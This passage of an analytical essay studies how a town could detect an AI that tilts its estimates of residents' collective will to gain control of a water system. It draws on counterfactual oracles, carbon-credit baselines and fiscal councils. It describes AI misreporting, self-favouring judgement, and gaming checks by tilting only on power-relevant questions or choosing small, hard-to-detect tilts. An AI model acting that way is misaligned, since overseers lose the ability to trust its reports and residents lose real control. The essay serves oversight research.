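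The request for a positive case almost never led the model to invent an effect. The judge marked all 30 of the resulting replies about the small study as factually wrong, but mostly because they claimed too confidently that there was no effect, the opposite of the requested slant. The request for brutal criticism was more damaging. It led the model to cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 replies and to make factual errors in 21 of 30 replies about the small study, although the paper's abstract describes such errors as concentrated in the other two combinations. When response length explained the apparent difference, the model made no factual errors, but its tone still shifted in 25 of 30 replies under the critical request.

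These results suggest that it may be easier for an AI to cast doubt on a clear no than to invent a yes. If the town would otherwise reject the proposal, doubt might be enough to delay the decision. The comparison is not quite fair, because the critical request included an instruction to ignore anything favourable. A user who made that request would know the reply was one-sided, but a council that hadn't made it might not.

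### Turning letters into numbers

An AI can also tilt an estimate before the statistical analysis begins, while it turns text into data. The water AI has a year of complaint letters and might use a language model to label each one as for or against more automation, a step researchers call annotation. Balani and Panda report that Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt changed the labels enough to reverse some statistical conclusions. The errors included finding effects that did not exist, missing real ones, and getting an effect's direction or size wrong.

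Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, also warn that researchers can adjust prompts, output formats and settings such as temperature until they get the result they want. In the town, a small adjustment could change which side has the majority, without anyone altering a letter or mislabelling a clear one. Suppose that, of 1,000 letters, 330 clearly favour more automation, 370 clearly oppose it and 300 are ambiguous. In one of the ambiguous letters, a resident might complain about low pressure and ask why nobody fixed it sooner, which could be a criticism of the AI or of the operator who has to approve its changes. If the model divides the ambiguous letters equally, 48 per cent of all the letters favour automation. If a slightly different prompt leads it to count 60 per cent of the ambiguous letters as favourable, the total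 rises to 51 per cent.

### Obedience and self-interest

In all the experiments where analysts steered their results, they were responding to an instruction. The enthusiastic prompt mentioned a paper that mattered to the user, but no analyst would have gained authority, computing time or a better score from a particular answer. The experiments show that some models can search for a favourable result and will do so when asked, but an obedient AI with no interest in the outcome could behave the same way.

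Asher and colleagues observed agents refusing an open request to cheat because they treated it as misconduct. This is some evidence against self-serving searches, since the agents might treat a search for their own benefit the same way. But an AI could also describe such a search in its own reasoning as a check on uncertainty, and the agents complied when the request came with that kind of description.

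The closest evidence that AI models are partial without being instructed to be comes from grading. Balani and Panda note that Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented a self-enhancement bias, the tendency of a language model judging answers to favour its own. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study faced a similar situation, because some of the analysts ran on the same model as the auditor. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5 per cent of the analyses by its own model and between 19 and 29 per cent of those by the other three. This may be favouritism, or its own model may have done better work. The auditor was not always more lenient towards its own model, since under the strongest instruction it rejected 48 per cent of that model's analyses and 32 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A judge might also favour its own model's work because the writing is familiar, even if it gains nothing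 from the grade.

A direct test would have an AI estimate what a group would have decided and would give the AI a benefit that depends on its estimate. None of these experiments does either.

### An experiment with a stake

Researchers could recruit 40 groups of residents and have each group discuss a local proposal and vote. The AI would have no contact with the groups, so each vote would show what that group decides without the AI's influence. The researchers would keep the results secret. They would give the AI a survey of each group taken before the discussion, along with some letters and council minutes, and let it choose how to estimate the share of yes votes.

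The AI would make each estimate in separate runs, with no memory of earlier ones, under three conditions:

1. The estimate has no consequence for the AI.
2. An estimated majority for yes gives the AI more authority in a later task, which makes a high score easier.
3. An estimated majority for no gives it the same advantage.

The last condition is needed because a model might lean towards yes for other reasons, such as a general habit of agreeing. If $\bar X_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar X_{\text{no}}$ are the average estimates when the AI gains from a yes and from a no, its tilt is

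$$\tau=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar X_{\text{yes}}-\bar X_{\text{no}}\right).$$

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from its resistance to pressures that lead elsewhere, and this design would measure the two separately. Suppose 47 per cent of a group voted yes, and the AI's average estimate is 52 per cent when it gains from a yes and 48 per cent when it gains from a no. The tilt is 2 points, half the gap between the estimates. Their midpoint is 50, which is 3 points too high for reasons unrelated to the stake. Without the real vote, the researchers could still measure the tilt, but they couldn't tell how accurate each estimate was or whether the stake had made the AI wrong about the majority.

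The experiment would be affordable. If estimates for one group vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 100 runs in each condition would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two conditions at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing the 40 groups would show whether the effect holds for different questions and whether it is larger when the vote is close. The researchers could also repeat the test with a method they chose themselves. If the tilt disappeared, the AI's choice of method would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the AI would have to be misreporting its results or departing from the method.

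The hardest part is giving the AI a real stake. A model told in a prompt that a yes vote will bring it more authority may not believe it, may not care, or may recognise the test and behave well. Researchers could instead train some copies of a model on tasks where favourable estimates earn higher scores, train other copies only to match real votes, and compare them on votes that neither group had seen. This would test whether training can produce a tilt without any instruction. A model that showed no tilt in the prompt version could still acquire one this way.

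## Why a wrong estimate is hard to detect

An election forecaster can compare each forecast with the count. If the forecast for a proposal is 52 per cent and it gets 47, the forecast missed by 5 points, and after a few elections anyone can see whether the forecaster leans to one side. There is no count to compare with the water AI's estimate. Suppose it reports that 52 per cent of residents would have voted yes, and the council drops the operator's approval step. Residents never hold the vote that the charter describes, with two weeks of discussion and a silent AI, and they wouldn't hold it if the AI had reported a no either.

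Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He considers a unit $u$, which could be a person, a plot of land or a town, and two things that could happen to it, a treatment $t$ and a control $c$. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the result if the unit gets the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the result if it gets the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

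$$Y_t(u)-Y_c(u),$$

and nobody can observe it, because nobody can observe both results on the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one. In the town, the treatment is the AI's influence, and $Y_c(u)$ is the counterfactual collective will.

People often feel that they know both results anyway. In another of Holland's examples, someone flicks a switch, the light comes on, and it seems obvious that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That belief assumes that the light doesn't come on by itself. If it had been flickering all evening, the person would be much less sure. Opinion in a town also changes a lot on its own, which makes it similarly hard to be sure what the town would otherwise have decided.

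Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to assume that things stay the same, as the council would if it used last year's vote on a similar proposal as a guide to this one. The other is to give the treatment to some units, withhold it from others and compare the averages. This could show how far off an AI's estimates are across many votes, but not on a particular vote.

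### Asking the residents afterwards

Asking the residents later may not reveal a wrong estimate. Suppose the council holds a vote a year after the change, and 60 per cent want to keep it. By then the residents have read another year of the AI's reports, which are their main source of information on how well the AI is doing. They may also have come to like the change for good reasons they wouldn't have predicted, such as fewer leaks. Either could have raised support from 47 per cent at the start, so the vote wouldn't show that the AI had estimated correctly. Similarly, in an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then approve of what it had shown him.

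A rejection wouldn't show whether the estimate was right either, because the residents might have voted yes a year ago and then regretted it when a main burst. Asking them how they would have voted then doesn't help much, because they have to answer with the opinions they hold now. To learn what people decide without the AI's influence, the council has to shield some people from it before they decide.

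### Sealing the estimate

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out such an arrangement for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can still change the world through its answers. If it forecasts that a company will do well, investors who read the forecast may make it come true.

Their counterfactual oracle writes down its answer, and a random event with a small probability, which they call an erasure, then determines what happens to it. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer. With an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is therefore

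$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $o$ is the oracle's answer, $F$ is the true value, and $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle maximises its expected score by giving its honest expectation. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. Because only erased answers earn anything, the oracle's best answer is what it expects $F$ to be if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by swaying its readers, since it earns nothing in any case where it has readers.

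Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If the public saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, would therefore earn 7.8. As the network trained, its error fell to zero in the cases where nobody saw the forecast, but not in the cases where the public did. The network was meant to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, so someone who compared the published forecasts with the actual profits would have marked correct answers as wrong.

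A town that regularly put questions to its AI could adapt this. For each question, the AI would seal its estimate of the yes share in an envelope, and the town clerk would then draw lots. Usually the council would open the envelope and act on the estimate. Occasionally it would keep the AI silent for two weeks, let the residents decide by a binding vote, and open the envelope only after the count. Such a vote is a real-run check, in which people shielded from the AI's influence actually decide, so the council can compare the estimate with an outcome.

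The AI must give its estimates before it can know which questions the residents will decide. Otherwise it could estimate those honestly and tilt the rest. If an answer is erased, the council also can't put the same question to another AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first AI would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Sealing the estimate in an envelope keeps it from influencing the vote, but doesn't undo the influence of two years of cheerful monthly reports. The check therefore suits a baseline that begins when the clerk draws lots. If the charter's baseline begins on the day the AI arrived, no later vote can reproduce it.

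*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. No answer ever has to be withheld, but the town would also lose the vote that the council needs for its comparison.

### How large the penalty must be

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, but the water AI can benefit. If people open the envelope and find a yes, the AI gets control of the valves and a better score for leaks. Its designers would therefore have to penalise it heavily enough, when a check exposes a tilted estimate, that tilting lowers its expected score.

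Let $e$ be the probability of a check and $d$ the probability that a check exposes a tilt. Let $G$ be the AI's gain from a tilt that goes unchecked and $P$ the penalty for exposure. In a checked case the residents' vote decides, so the tilt gains nothing. On average, then, tilting yields

$$(1-e)\,G-e\,d\,P,$$

which is negative only if

$$P>\frac{(1-e)\,G}{e\,d}.$$

If the residents decide 5 per cent of the questions and a check exposes half of all tilts, the penalty must be more than 38 times the gain (0.95 / (0.05 × 0.5)). The table gives this multiple for other cases.

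| Share of questions checked | Check exposes 50% of tilts | Check exposes 90% of tilts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 21 |
| 10% | 18 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 |

Engineers can easily subtract 38 times the gain from a score during training. A council would find it much harder to impose such a penalty on a system in use. If the gain is a year's control of the valves, the matching penalty is 38 years without control, and the town will probably have replaced the AI long before then. More frequent checks quickly reduce the multiple, but each check requires a fortnight of silence and a vote, which the town wanted to avoid by using an estimate.

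The same calculation applies to an AI that never considers whether tilting is worth the risk. If training includes the checks and penalties, the calculation shows whether training would favour a habit of tilting or remove it.

### How many people to shield

A vote of the whole town measures the yes share exactly but is expensive. The council might instead shield a random sample of residents and let them discuss the proposal and vote. If the true yes share is 47 per cent and the sample contains 400 people, the usual margin of error is

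$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times0.53}{400}}\approx0.049,$$

or about 4.9 points either way. If the AI claimed 56 per cent, a sample of this size would contradict it about 95 per cent of the time. If it claimed 51 per cent, the sample would contradict it only about 36 per cent of the time, although this claim also produces a majority. To catch the smaller tilt four times out of five, the council would need about 1,200 people, all of whom would have to avoid the AI's reports, and neighbours who quote them, for two weeks.

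If 5 per cent of questions are checked, then at these detection rates the penalty must be 20 times the gain to deter an AI from claiming 56 per cent, and 53 times the gain to deter it from claiming 51 per cent. An AI that wants a majority has good reason to choose the smaller tilt, which is harder to deter.

Honest mistakes make this worse. Suppose the AI's honest estimates typically miss by 5 points, as the specifications did in the earlier example. An honest estimate would then fail a test against 400 people about 38 per cent of the time. If $f$ is this rate of false alarms, honesty costs $efP$ on average, and the condition becomes

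$$P>\frac{(1-e)\,G}{e\,(d-f)}.$$

For the claim of 51 per cent, $d$ is 36 per cent and $f$ is 38 per cent. The council would punish honest estimates slightly more often than tilted ones, so no penalty would work, however large.

The council could do better by averaging over many checks, because honest errors tend to cancel out and a consistent tilt does not. This is Holland's statistical solution to the problem. On the same assumptions, about 16 checks would give a four-in-five chance of exposing an average tilt of 4 points. If the council checked 5 per cent of its questions, 16 checks would take about 320 questions, or 32 years at ten a year. A supplier that served a hundred towns could collect that many checks in a few months. But an AI that tilted only on the few questions that gave it more authority, and estimated honestly on bus routes and library hours, would keep its average tilt close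 to zero.

### Scoring without an outcome

Some scoring rules need no outcome at all. Drazen Prelec proposed the best known, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer $k$ then earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who gave it and $\bar y_k$ is the share they predicted, on a geometric average. Answers that turn out to be more common than people expected therefore score well. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who holds an opinion will tend to expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, so the sincere answer is the best bet.

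In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out peer prediction, a method that uses one person's report to forecast another's and pays the first person based on the forecast's accuracy. If two inspectors look at the same pipe, each one's honest report predicts the other's well.

Both methods reward people for reporting what they believe, but the scores don't show whether people agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Suppose the council asks ten estimators whether the town would have voted yes. Nine use a model that counts the support the AI gained through flattery as the residents' own, and they answer yes. The tenth has a better model and correctly answers no. If all ten predicted that 80 per cent would say yes, each yes scores ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, and the correct no gets ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Peer prediction would also give the tenth estimator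 a low score, because its answer is a poor guide to what the next estimator will say.

The truth serum can give a higher score to a well-informed minority. If all ten had predicted that 95 per cent would say yes, the one who said no would have scored 0.69 and each of the others slightly below zero. But the two cases differ only in what the estimators expected of one another, and the town's hypothetical vote is the same in both. Copies of one AI could also all answer yes without communicating, and they would score well under the simpler forms of peer prediction.

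When the council asks the residents a year later, it could try the truth serum on the residents themselves. They might well answer sincerely, but so would residents whom the AI had persuaded, so sincere answers might not reveal that the estimate was wrong.

### Forest carbon credits

In the large market for forest carbon credits, parties with a financial stake have for years estimated what would have happened without their projects, and outsiders have since tried to check those estimates. Under a scheme called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects a forest and sells credits, each standing for a tonne of carbon dioxide that the forest would otherwise have released. The number of credits depends on a baseline, the amount of deforestation expected without the project. According to Verra, the largest certifier, the project's developers calculate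 the baseline, accredited auditors validate it, and Verra decides whether to register the project. A higher baseline brings more credits, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same forest without the project.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023; final version in *Science*), West, Wunder and colleagues tested these baselines in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each project site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of areas in the same country that had no REDD+ project. They chose areas under similar pressure and weighted them so that their combined rate of forest loss before the project matched the site's. They used the control's later forest loss to estimate what the site would have lost without the project. They dropped five of the 31 sites because the match was poor. Six of the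 remaining 26 showed some evidence of losing less forest than their controls.

Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for a comparison. According to the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*, these projects had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020. The final version of the study linked only 5.4 million of these, about 6 per cent, to real reductions. Sixteen of the 18 projects had predicted far more deforestation than occurred at their comparison sites. Buyers had already used 14.6 million of the credits to offset their own emissions.

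Developers had a lot of latitude in setting baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, applied the four methods that Verra had approved to four existing projects. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. This doesn't prove that developers chose methods to get more credits. West, Wunder and colleagues list deliberate inflation, poor foresight and a rule that fixed baselines for ten years as possible causes, and their comparison can't separate the three.

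Verra defended the baselines in its reply to an early version of the study. It said the study's controls left out social and economic causes of deforestation, and that some of the controls were probably under no serious threat of deforestation. It also objected to judging projects by their predictions, since it issues credits only after measuring what happened to the forest. Verra does measure the project's own forest, but the credit calculation still compares that measurement with a predicted baseline.

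Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a more detailed case. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra. They argued that errors in the satellite data hide successful projects. Suppose the data detect a share $R_d$ of real deforestation and wrongly mark a share $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared. If two areas of equal size really lost $D_1$ and $D_2$, the data will show a difference of only

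$$(D_1-D_2)(R_d-R_f).$$

A project that stopped all deforestation would seem to have stopped 11 per cent of it, given the error rates that one study found in drier parts of Africa (0.19 and 0.08). It would seem to have stopped 83 per cent given the data providers' own figures for wet tropical forest.

Mitchard and colleagues also found some strange matches. For one project in the dense rainforest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. When they removed one filter that West and colleagues had used to choose control areas, the results for seven sites reversed. A Colombian site went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more. The outside evaluators therefore also had choices to make that could change the result. Correcting what Mitchard and colleagues regard as two calculation errors raised the share of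 genuine credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, which they acknowledge is still far from 100.

Later work supports the main finding, but in a milder form. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much reduction as the evaluations supported, with a plausible range from 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of this, and the average ratio per project was 4.1. Thales West, who led the 2023 study, is a co-author, and two of the six evaluations are his, so the paper is only partly an independent check.

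Swinfield and colleagues tested the objection about satellite data on 36 projects. Inside the project areas, one of the public datasets showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17. They couldn't repeat the test in the areas that developers had used to set their baselines, because the project documents didn't report the figures. For the 17 projects that had published maps of those areas, they found that the areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and so more exposed to clearing. They attribute most of the excess to this choice of areas and to flexible prediction methods, used by developers and certifiers who both earned more when there were more credits. They also concede that nobody can directly verify the evaluations, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the forest without the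 project.

It seems fairly safe to conclude that the projects as a group claimed far too much, but a figure for any one project is much less certain. Even the conclusion about the group required dozens of projects, satellite records going back to 2000, and large areas of forest without such projects for comparison. The town has only one water system and no record of what its residents would think if the AI had never written to them. Neighbouring towns could serve as controls, unless the same AI also runs their water.

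### Decisions that no real run can imitate

The town could find out whether its residents would permanently give the AI control of the water system by shielding them and letting them vote on that question. But then it would have their decision and wouldn't need an estimate. The town could also check the AI's estimates on other questions, but most of those don't involve giving the AI control of the water system, so the AI may behave differently on them.

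An estimate is hard to check when the group can't decide until much later. The AI might propose a reservoir that will mainly serve people who are now children, and estimate that they would approve of it as adults. If they vote on it thirty years later, the council will have built the reservoir long before. The reservoir and the AI will also have shaped the town they have lived in, so their approval might not show that the original estimate was right.

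Other estimates concern people who will never exist. Yudkowsky wanted to know what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, but nobody can recruit a sample of such people. The closest substitutes are deliberative polls like the one on Shin-Kori, in which ordinary citizens had briefings, access to experts and three days to deliberate. If a shielded panel of that sort voted no, the AI could answer that a wiser panel, with another month to think, would have voted yes. If the council convened that second panel and it also voted no, the AI could give the same answer again.

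## Giving the estimate to someone else, or fixing the method in advance

The town can't hold a vote to check most of its AI's estimates, but it can try to keep the AI's stake in the answer from influencing them. The council could use an external estimator, meaning a person, body or model with no stake in the answer. Or it could let the AI make the estimate by a method the council fixed before anyone knew what answer the method would give.

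### What independence requires

Suppose the council hires a polling firm to estimate how the residents would have voted. The firm would not control any valves, but it would still gain from a yes if it also hoped to sell the town a yearly review of the AI's new powers. Similarly, the organisations that certified forest carbon credits were separate from the project developers, but they also earned more when there were more credits.

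The firm needs its own data as well. Suppose it gives equal weight to its own survey, which correctly shows 47 per cent support, and to the AI's summary of the complaint letters, which shows 55 per cent. Even an honest firm will then report 51 per cent, because the AI's summary is already tilted.

The same goes for the firm's tools. If the firm simulates the residents with a copy of the water AI, the copy will have any habit of overestimating support that the AI picked up in training. A model from another developer might not have that habit, though different models can make the same errors.

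The AI should also have no say in who makes the estimate. Suppose five honest firms submit trial estimates with independent errors of 5 points, and the AI recommends the firm with the highest. The highest estimate will average 52.8 per cent. This is specification search with firms in place of specifications. People can do it too. For example, a council that wanted to save the operator's salary could keep replacing its firm until one reported a yes.

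### Honest but less capable

The water AI can probably estimate the town's views more accurately than any polling firm can. Suppose its honest estimates typically miss by 3 points and the firm's by 8. If true support were 47 per cent, the honest AI would wrongly estimate that a majority was in favour 16 per cent of the time, and the firm would do so 35 per cent of the time. Replacing an honest AI with the firm would more than double the risk of handing over the valves by mistake.

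If the AI adds just 2 points to every estimate, it will wrongly show a majority 37 per cent of the time, more often than the firm. Its typical miss will still be only 3.6 points, compared with the firm's 8, so a council that looked only at accuracy would keep the AI. The tilt would also make the AI more likely to be right in a town where a narrow majority favoured the proposal. The case for the firm is therefore strongest if the council thinks it worse to wrongly give away authority than to wrongly withhold it.

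The firm may try to close the gap by asking the AI for help. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found signs of a similar problem among international agencies that forecast government budgets, whose forecasts had some of the same faults as the governments' own. They suggest that the agencies' staff lacked information and, in trying to learn what governments privately knew, may have absorbed the governments' political bias too. The town could reduce this risk by giving the firm the original letters and pump records instead of the AI's summaries. But the firm would still depend on the AI for some facts, such as what it had told each resident who asked about safety.

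### Official budget forecasts

Governments have long had a stake in the figures they estimate. An optimistic budget forecast, for example, lets a government avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with later results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows how over-optimistic the forecasts were on average.

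| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Economic growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Larger errors are normal at longer horizons, but an honest forecaster's errors should fall on both sides. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more scope for wishful thinking, as latitude does in the town. Three years ahead, American and British budget forecasts were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP. The two countries' average deficits were about that size, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. Some of the error may instead come from governments announcing ambitious budgets and then overspending.

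The euro countries had agreed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, but Frankel found that their forecasts became especially over-optimistic during booms. He concludes that political leaders met their targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. A town that lets its AI take authority only when it estimates that a majority would agree creates the same temptation, because the estimate is easier to change than the residents' views.

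Chile's solution is particularly relevant because it depends on long-run trends, which nobody can observe. Since 2000, its government has had to meet a budget target, and may run a larger deficit only to the extent that output or the price of copper is below its trend. A finance minister who estimated the trends could always blame a deficit on temporary bad luck. Chile therefore gave that job to two panels of experts, one for output and one for copper, while politicians still decide on taxes and spending.

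According to Frankel, Chile has avoided over-optimistic forecasts, even in booms. Its budget balance was better than the forecast made a year earlier by an average of 1.4 per cent of GDP. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, and Chile created the panels in 2000, so they can't explain most of it. Forecasts in South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were also too pessimistic on average. Frankel mentions that Canada's government may have been trying to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. A polling firm that feared blame for an accident at the waterworks might lean towards a no for a similar reason.

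Many more countries now have independent fiscal councils, public bodies that produce or assess budget forecasts. Every EU country except Poland has one, according to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*. Later studies mostly find that they help:

- Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, though they call this evidence tentative.
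- *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* reports that an independent body that produces the forecasts reduces over-optimism when a country is breaking the 3 per cent limit.
- Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off*, studied budget forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, making use of the fact that countries introduced such bodies at different times. Introducing one reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending.

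Comparing countries before and after they created a council gives better evidence than comparing countries with and without one, because careful governments may be more likely to create councils. But smaller errors don't always mean less bias, and some councils are more independent than others. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* describes an index of design features that is meant to distinguish genuine councils from smokescreens.

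The town should expect less from its polling firm than these results suggest. Anyone can compare a budget forecast with the actual budget within a few years, so a fiscal council has a reputation to protect and can learn from its mistakes. The firm would estimate the result of a vote that never happens, so it could be careless for years without anyone noticing.

### Fixing the method in advance

If the AI does make the estimate, the council can remove its freedom to choose a method after seeing the answers. The procedure has four steps:

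1. Write down the specification, including the data, the language model, the prompts, the treatment of undecided residents and the weight given to each district.
2. Freeze the model and the data before anyone knows which proposals will come up. The town clerk keeps copies, so that nobody can replace them later.
3. Run the method once and report the result.
4. Publish every departure from the plan, with the reason for it.

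In the earlier example, fixing the method in advance lowers the chance of a false majority from over 99 per cent, when the AI can choose among 20 independent specifications, to 27 per cent. It prevents the bias that comes from choosing, but doesn't make the method more accurate.

If the council can't agree on one specification, it can permit several, as long as it also fixes a rule for choosing among them. If the clerk draws one of the 20 by lot, the chance of a false majority is again 27 per cent. The plan also has to define "once", because a language model's output varies from run to run. It might require the average of 50 runs and include a rule for runs that crash, so that the AI can't treat an unwelcome result as a technical fault.

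Fixing the method in advance can fail to prevent tilting if even one choice is left open. Economists often estimate the unknown numbers in a model by picking a few facts, called moments, that the model has to reproduce. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) shows that the choice of moments can make any value of an unknown number the only solution, often with little loss of apparent precision. If the council fixed the AI's model of the electorate but let the AI choose which facts about past votes the model must match, the AI might still have wide control over the estimate.

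The council can look for such gaps before it adopts a plan. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's written method, the estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team hadn't written down didn't change its conclusion. The researchers propose using the spread of estimates in such a test to find which unwritten choices matter most. The council could give its draft to several AI analysts with no stake in the town and clarify the wording wherever their estimates diverged. But the evidence comes from one method applied to a famous dataset on football referees. The models were probably trained on results published from that dataset, so memory may explain part of the agreement.

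Some departures from a plan are unavoidable, for instance if a supplier withdraws the frozen model. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) develops statistical corrections for studies that depart from their plans. The correction can make no difference or a large one, depending on the reason for the departure, so the town should publish its reasons as well as its changes. A supplier's decision to withdraw a model is unrelated to the likely answer, but replacing the model because 46 per cent "looked too low" brings back the bias the plan was meant to prevent.

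### Separating the roles

The council can also divide the work so that no single analyst both sees the results and makes choices that affect them. Gao and Xiao (2026) did this in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, using AI agents to re-examine 324 finance papers. Each paper reuses one of 13 natural experiments, events such as a new state law that affect some firms and not others. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data where necessary, tried to reproduce the main result, and then tested it under many alternative specifications. The table shows how Gao and Xiao restricted the agents.

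| Task | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Rebuild and review the data | May not test how any outcome relates to the event |
| Find errors when the reproduced result misses the published one | May not search for specifications that come closer to it |
| Choose the alternative specifications and the statistical test | Must finish before any agent estimates an alternative |
| Estimate the alternatives | A different agent checks the code |

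One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid. The second agent then combined the valid and questionable options for the most important choices into a fixed set of specifications, typically 192. No agent checked its own work or read outside criticism of the paper.

These restrictions limit selection, but they don't prevent ordinary mistakes. The agents that checked the code found serious problems in 186 of the 324 papers at first, and 69 papers still had at least one at the end. The separation was also incomplete, because the agent that listed the choices had read the paper and seen the reproduced result, so it could have guessed which options would weaken the finding. Gao and Xiao's agents had no reason to use that knowledge, but the water AI would have one.

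Hiding the results from an analyst works only if the analyst can't predict how its choices will affect them. In a complicated financial dataset, it may be hard to tell whether removing some firms will strengthen or weaken a result. In the town, though, the AI could easily predict that counting ambiguous letters as favourable would raise the yes share. The council should therefore have someone without a stake prepare the data, even if that person never sees the estimate.

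### Limiting the AI's choice of estimator

Fixing one method wastes whatever the AI knows about which methods suit the town. Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, asks how to use an expert's knowledge without letting the expert's preferences into the result. In the paper's model, a designer, such as a journal or a drug regulator, wants an accurate estimate of a treatment's average effect in an experiment. An investigator knows more about the experiment but may want a particular answer. The designer limits which estimators (rules for turning data into an estimate) the investigator may use, and the investigator picks one before the data arrive.

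Committing in advance is not enough, because the investigator could commit to an estimator that leans towards the preferred answer. Spiess therefore has the designer fix the bias, for example by allowing only unbiased estimators, which are right on average. Let $\tau$ be the true effect, $\hat\tau$ the estimate and $\tilde\tau$ the figure that the investigator would like to see. For any unbiased estimator,

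$$E(\hat\tau-\tilde\tau)^2=E(\hat\tau-\tau)^2+(\tau-\tilde\tau)^2.$$

The investigator wants to make the left side small. On the right, the first term measures inaccuracy, and the second doesn't depend on the estimator. The investigator can therefore get closer to the preferred figure only by making the estimate more accurate, which is also what the designer wants.

Spiess illustrates this with a worker who would earn $1,190 after a training course and $1,080 without it, so the true effect of the course is $110. A coin flip decides whether the worker takes the course, so the investigator sees only one of the two earnings. Before seeing it, the investigator guesses the worker's earnings, say $1,100. The estimated effect is twice the amount by which actual earnings exceed the guess, with the sign reversed if the worker didn't take the course. This gives 2 × (1,190 − 1,100) = $180 with the course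 and −2 × (1,080 − 1,100) = $40 without it, which average $110.

An investigator who wanted a large effect might guess $500. The two possible estimates would then be $1,380 and −$1,160, which still average $110. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but can't shift its average. The guess can even come from searching through many specifications, as long as whoever makes it has not seen that worker's own result.

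This argument depends on random assignment and on observing what happens to people with and without the treatment. In general, if $p$ is the probability of treatment, $d$ is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, $y$ is the observed result and $\hat y$ the guess, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\frac{d-p}{p(1-p)}\,(y-\hat y).$$

In the town, the treatment is the AI's influence, which has reached everyone, so $p$ equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. Without residents whom the AI hasn't influenced, nobody can show that a method is right on average, so the council can't enforce a rule requiring an unbiased method. The AI could claim to be unbiased whichever specification it chose.

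The council could restore part of the argument by withholding next year's reports from half the households, chosen at random, and comparing support in the two halves. But this would measure only the influence of the new reports, not that of the previous two years' reports. The comparison also requires that households not influence one another, an assumption Spiess makes but one that can't be guaranteed in a small town.

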